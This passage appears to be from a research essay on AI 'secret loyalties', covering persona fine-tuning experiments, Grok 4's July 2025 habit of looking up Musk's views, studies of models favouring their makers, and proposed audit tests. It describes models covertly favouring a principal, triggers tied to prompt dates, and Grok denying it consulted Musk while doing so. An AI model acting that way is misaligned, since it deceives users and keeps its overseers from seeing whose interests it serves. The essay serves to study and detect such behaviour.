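The broad misalignment alone could also occur if the model were playing a generic Nazi leader rather than Hitler specifically. To rule this out, a tester can ask for details that were not among the 90 facts and that distinguish Hitler from Goebbels or Göring, such as his birthplace. A control model could also be trained on 90 similar facts, each from a different person's life. If it became equally misaligned, the cause would not be that the original facts all describe one man.

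Fine-tuning could tie a behaviour to Ruiz in a similar way, through texts about an unnamed councillor who represents the harbour ward, teaches chemistry and keeps bees. This would work only if the model already knew enough about Ruiz to recognise the councillor from those details. Searching the training data for Ruiz's name would find nothing, and Betley and colleagues warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such generalisation.

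### Being Ruiz and serving Ruiz

A model that has adopted Ruiz's persona answers as Ruiz would, while a model that has Ruiz as its principal can act for Ruiz's benefit in the voice of an ordinary assistant. Both would praise Ruiz's budget, so the original test doesn't distinguish them.

A model that adopts Ruiz's persona and a model that serves Ruiz's interests should differ when Ruiz is mistaken. Suppose Ruiz believes the budget will be popular, but figures in the prompt show that Ruiz would lose the next election because of it. The first model should defend the budget, and the second should advise withdrawing it. The Hitler experiment concerns only the first kind of model. Hitler died in 1945, so a model can imitate him but can do little to advance his interests.

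A third experiment shows that a persona's goals can change without further training. Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. It apparently learned the character from the training data and took the malevolent goals from its knowledge of the films. If a model learned to favour an office in this way, the date in a prompt might determine which office-holder it favoured.

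### What Grok 4 did in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The question did not mention Musk. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) give further examples.

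| Question | What Grok 4 did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Who do you support, Israel or Palestine? (one word) | Searched for Musk's posts, then answered "Israel" | Willison |
| The same question, asked by another user | Searched for Grok's own earlier statements, then answered "Palestine" | Willison |
| Who *should one* support? (one word) | Ran five searches and compared the arguments on each side | Willison |
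| Should we colonise Mars? | Began with Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer | AFP |
| Who do you support for mayor of New York? | Studied polls, then looked for Musk's views | AFP |
| What is the best type of mango? | Did not refer to Musk | The Decoder |

Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions, but did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok often checked Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation in a 15 July statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

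On this account, Grok had something like a role, "the owner of my maker", and used what it knew about the world to identify Musk as the person in that role. Neither xAI's statement nor the first-hand reports show that anyone deliberately trained it to do this, so the episode does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, which requires intent.

The role explains some of the examples better than others. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suggests in the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* that Grok took "Who do you support?" to mean "Who does xAI's leadership support?". That would explain why "who should one" led to such a different answer. But the question about Mars isn't about Grok's own opinion, and Musk is so closely associated with colonising Mars that a model might look up his posts whoever had built it. In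 Willison's test, the visible reasoning included Musk's influence but not his ownership of xAI. These details suggest that the behaviour is tied to Musk's identity as well as his role. Putting the same questions to other companies' models, with the same access to X, would show how much of the behaviour depends on his ownership of xAI.

Grok's answer to the question about the mayor comes closest to suggesting a goal. Grok found no recent posts by Musk about the election, so it considered whether one candidate's policies "could conflict with Elon's vision". It was inferring what Musk would want rather than copying an opinion he had stated. Still, agreeing with someone is different from advancing their interests, and this is a single answer. The searches also don't prove that Musk's posts changed Grok's answers. A researcher could test that by replacing the search results with posts in which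 Musk takes the opposite view.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed model, apparently Grok in this episode, that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. "Often" fits the published examples better, because the same question produced different searches on different occasions and AFP found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases.

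Asking Grok about its instructions was not a reliable way to discover the behaviour. When AFP asked whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, Grok denied it, saying this was not "a default or mandated step". The denial was accurate about the system prompt, but the model still consulted him.

### Does knowing a principal make loyalty easy to train?

Grok could identify xAI's owner without being given the name. Large models store similar information about thousands of people and organisations, and people disagree about how much this would help someone train a secret loyalty.

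One view is that pretraining knowledge of the principal would help enormously. If a prompt tells a large model to favour a major political party covertly, the model can draw on pretraining text about what the party wants, which actions would help it and how a covert supporter would behave. That text is full of advertisers, influencers and propagandists who conceal their aims, so training would only have to bring out an existing pattern. People who hold this view accept that an invented trade union would be harder, because the model would have no information about its aims.

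The opposing view is that the model has the knowledge, but that knowing exactly what a party wants doesn't by itself make a model pursue it. A prompt can state the loyalty outright, whereas fine-tuning has to convey it through examples, and the model may learn only a habit that works in similar situations. On this view, teaching a goal that carries over to new situations probably takes much more data than teaching a fixed response to a trigger, though nobody knows how much more.

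The Hitler experiment partly supports the first view, because 90 facts were enough to bring out a whole character that the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues' results also partly support it, because models combined a newly trained fact with one from pretraining much better than they combined two newly trained facts. *Loyalty Capture* goes further, since its models leaned towards an executive's interests with no special training. But those models were responding to information in the prompt, and the model in the Hitler experiment adopted a persona, which does not require pursuing anyone else's interests. Neither result shows that a few examples can instil a lasting goal of serving a principal.

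The evidence for the opposing view has gaps too. Lamerton and Roger's models presumably knew a good deal about politician A, yet their loyalty was still unreliable after about 60,000 conversations. But the models' earlier training to refuse may explain much of that, rather than the difficulty of instilling a loyalty. 2vane's models learned to like their principals without becoming sensitive to what those principals stood to gain. These models seem to have had the knowledge without the disposition, but their principals were invented, and on the first view, invented principals are already the harder case.

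A fairer test would use three principals: a famous one, an invented one, and a second invented one whose aims the prompt explains. The researcher would train a separate model for each, using the same number of examples, and check whether it helps its principal in ways the examples did not include. If explaining the aims led a model to help an invented principal as much as another model helped the famous one, lack of knowledge was the obstacle. If all three models could say what would help their principal but none acted on it, they would lack the disposition to help.

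### When the office changes hands

If Grok's behaviour followed the role of xAI's owner, a new owner should have taken Musk's place. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), but the acquisition did not test this because Musk owned both companies. A model that continued to consult him could have been following either the person or the role.

The distinction also matters for xAI's remedy. In July 2025 the company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This line names the current owner, so it would not cover an outside buyer. In a second, more general change, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. According to The Decoder, xAI had also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

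Researchers can change which company a model identifies as its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had just been assigned, with differences between identities of more than one standard deviation. Models told they were Kingo, a fictional AI, strongly preferred Ramp AI, the equally fictional company that had supposedly trained them.

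This is good evidence that the models favour a role and that a prompt can change who fills it. The models could not have learned to favour Ramp AI in training, because it does not exist. But the experiment measured which company the models preferred, not whether they would act for it. The models also kept their associations with particular people. They consistently rated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, above Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Altman above Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which the researchers attribute to how well known each of them is. A new office-holder might therefore inherit only part of a model's favour, and the rest would depend on what the model already associates with that person.

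Models also do not always favour their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) estimates how much more each model downplays controversies about its own company than controversies about others. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.183, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.017 was compatible with zero. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post tagging an AI company and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 per cent lower when it tagged Google. A model may favour its maker in one task but not in another, so a test of what happens when a model changes owner should use a task in which it clearly favoured the old owner.

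A model's weights do not change when an office changes hands, so a model trained while Ruiz was treasurer may go on treating Ruiz as the treasurer until a prompt or a search result corrects it. A tester should therefore state in the prompt that Chen has taken over, ask the model who the treasurer is, and then give it one budget from each councillor. If the model names Chen but still favours Ruiz's budget, its behaviour probably depends on the person or the name.

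The interests of the person and the office can also conflict before anyone leaves. Suppose Ruiz, while still treasurer, wants to trade away the treasurer's powers for a better job. A model loyal to Ruiz should support the plan, while a model loyal to the office should oppose it. An auditor who suspects loyalty to an office therefore needs to test the office's interests separately from its holder's, and to include both the person who held it when the model was trained and the current holder.
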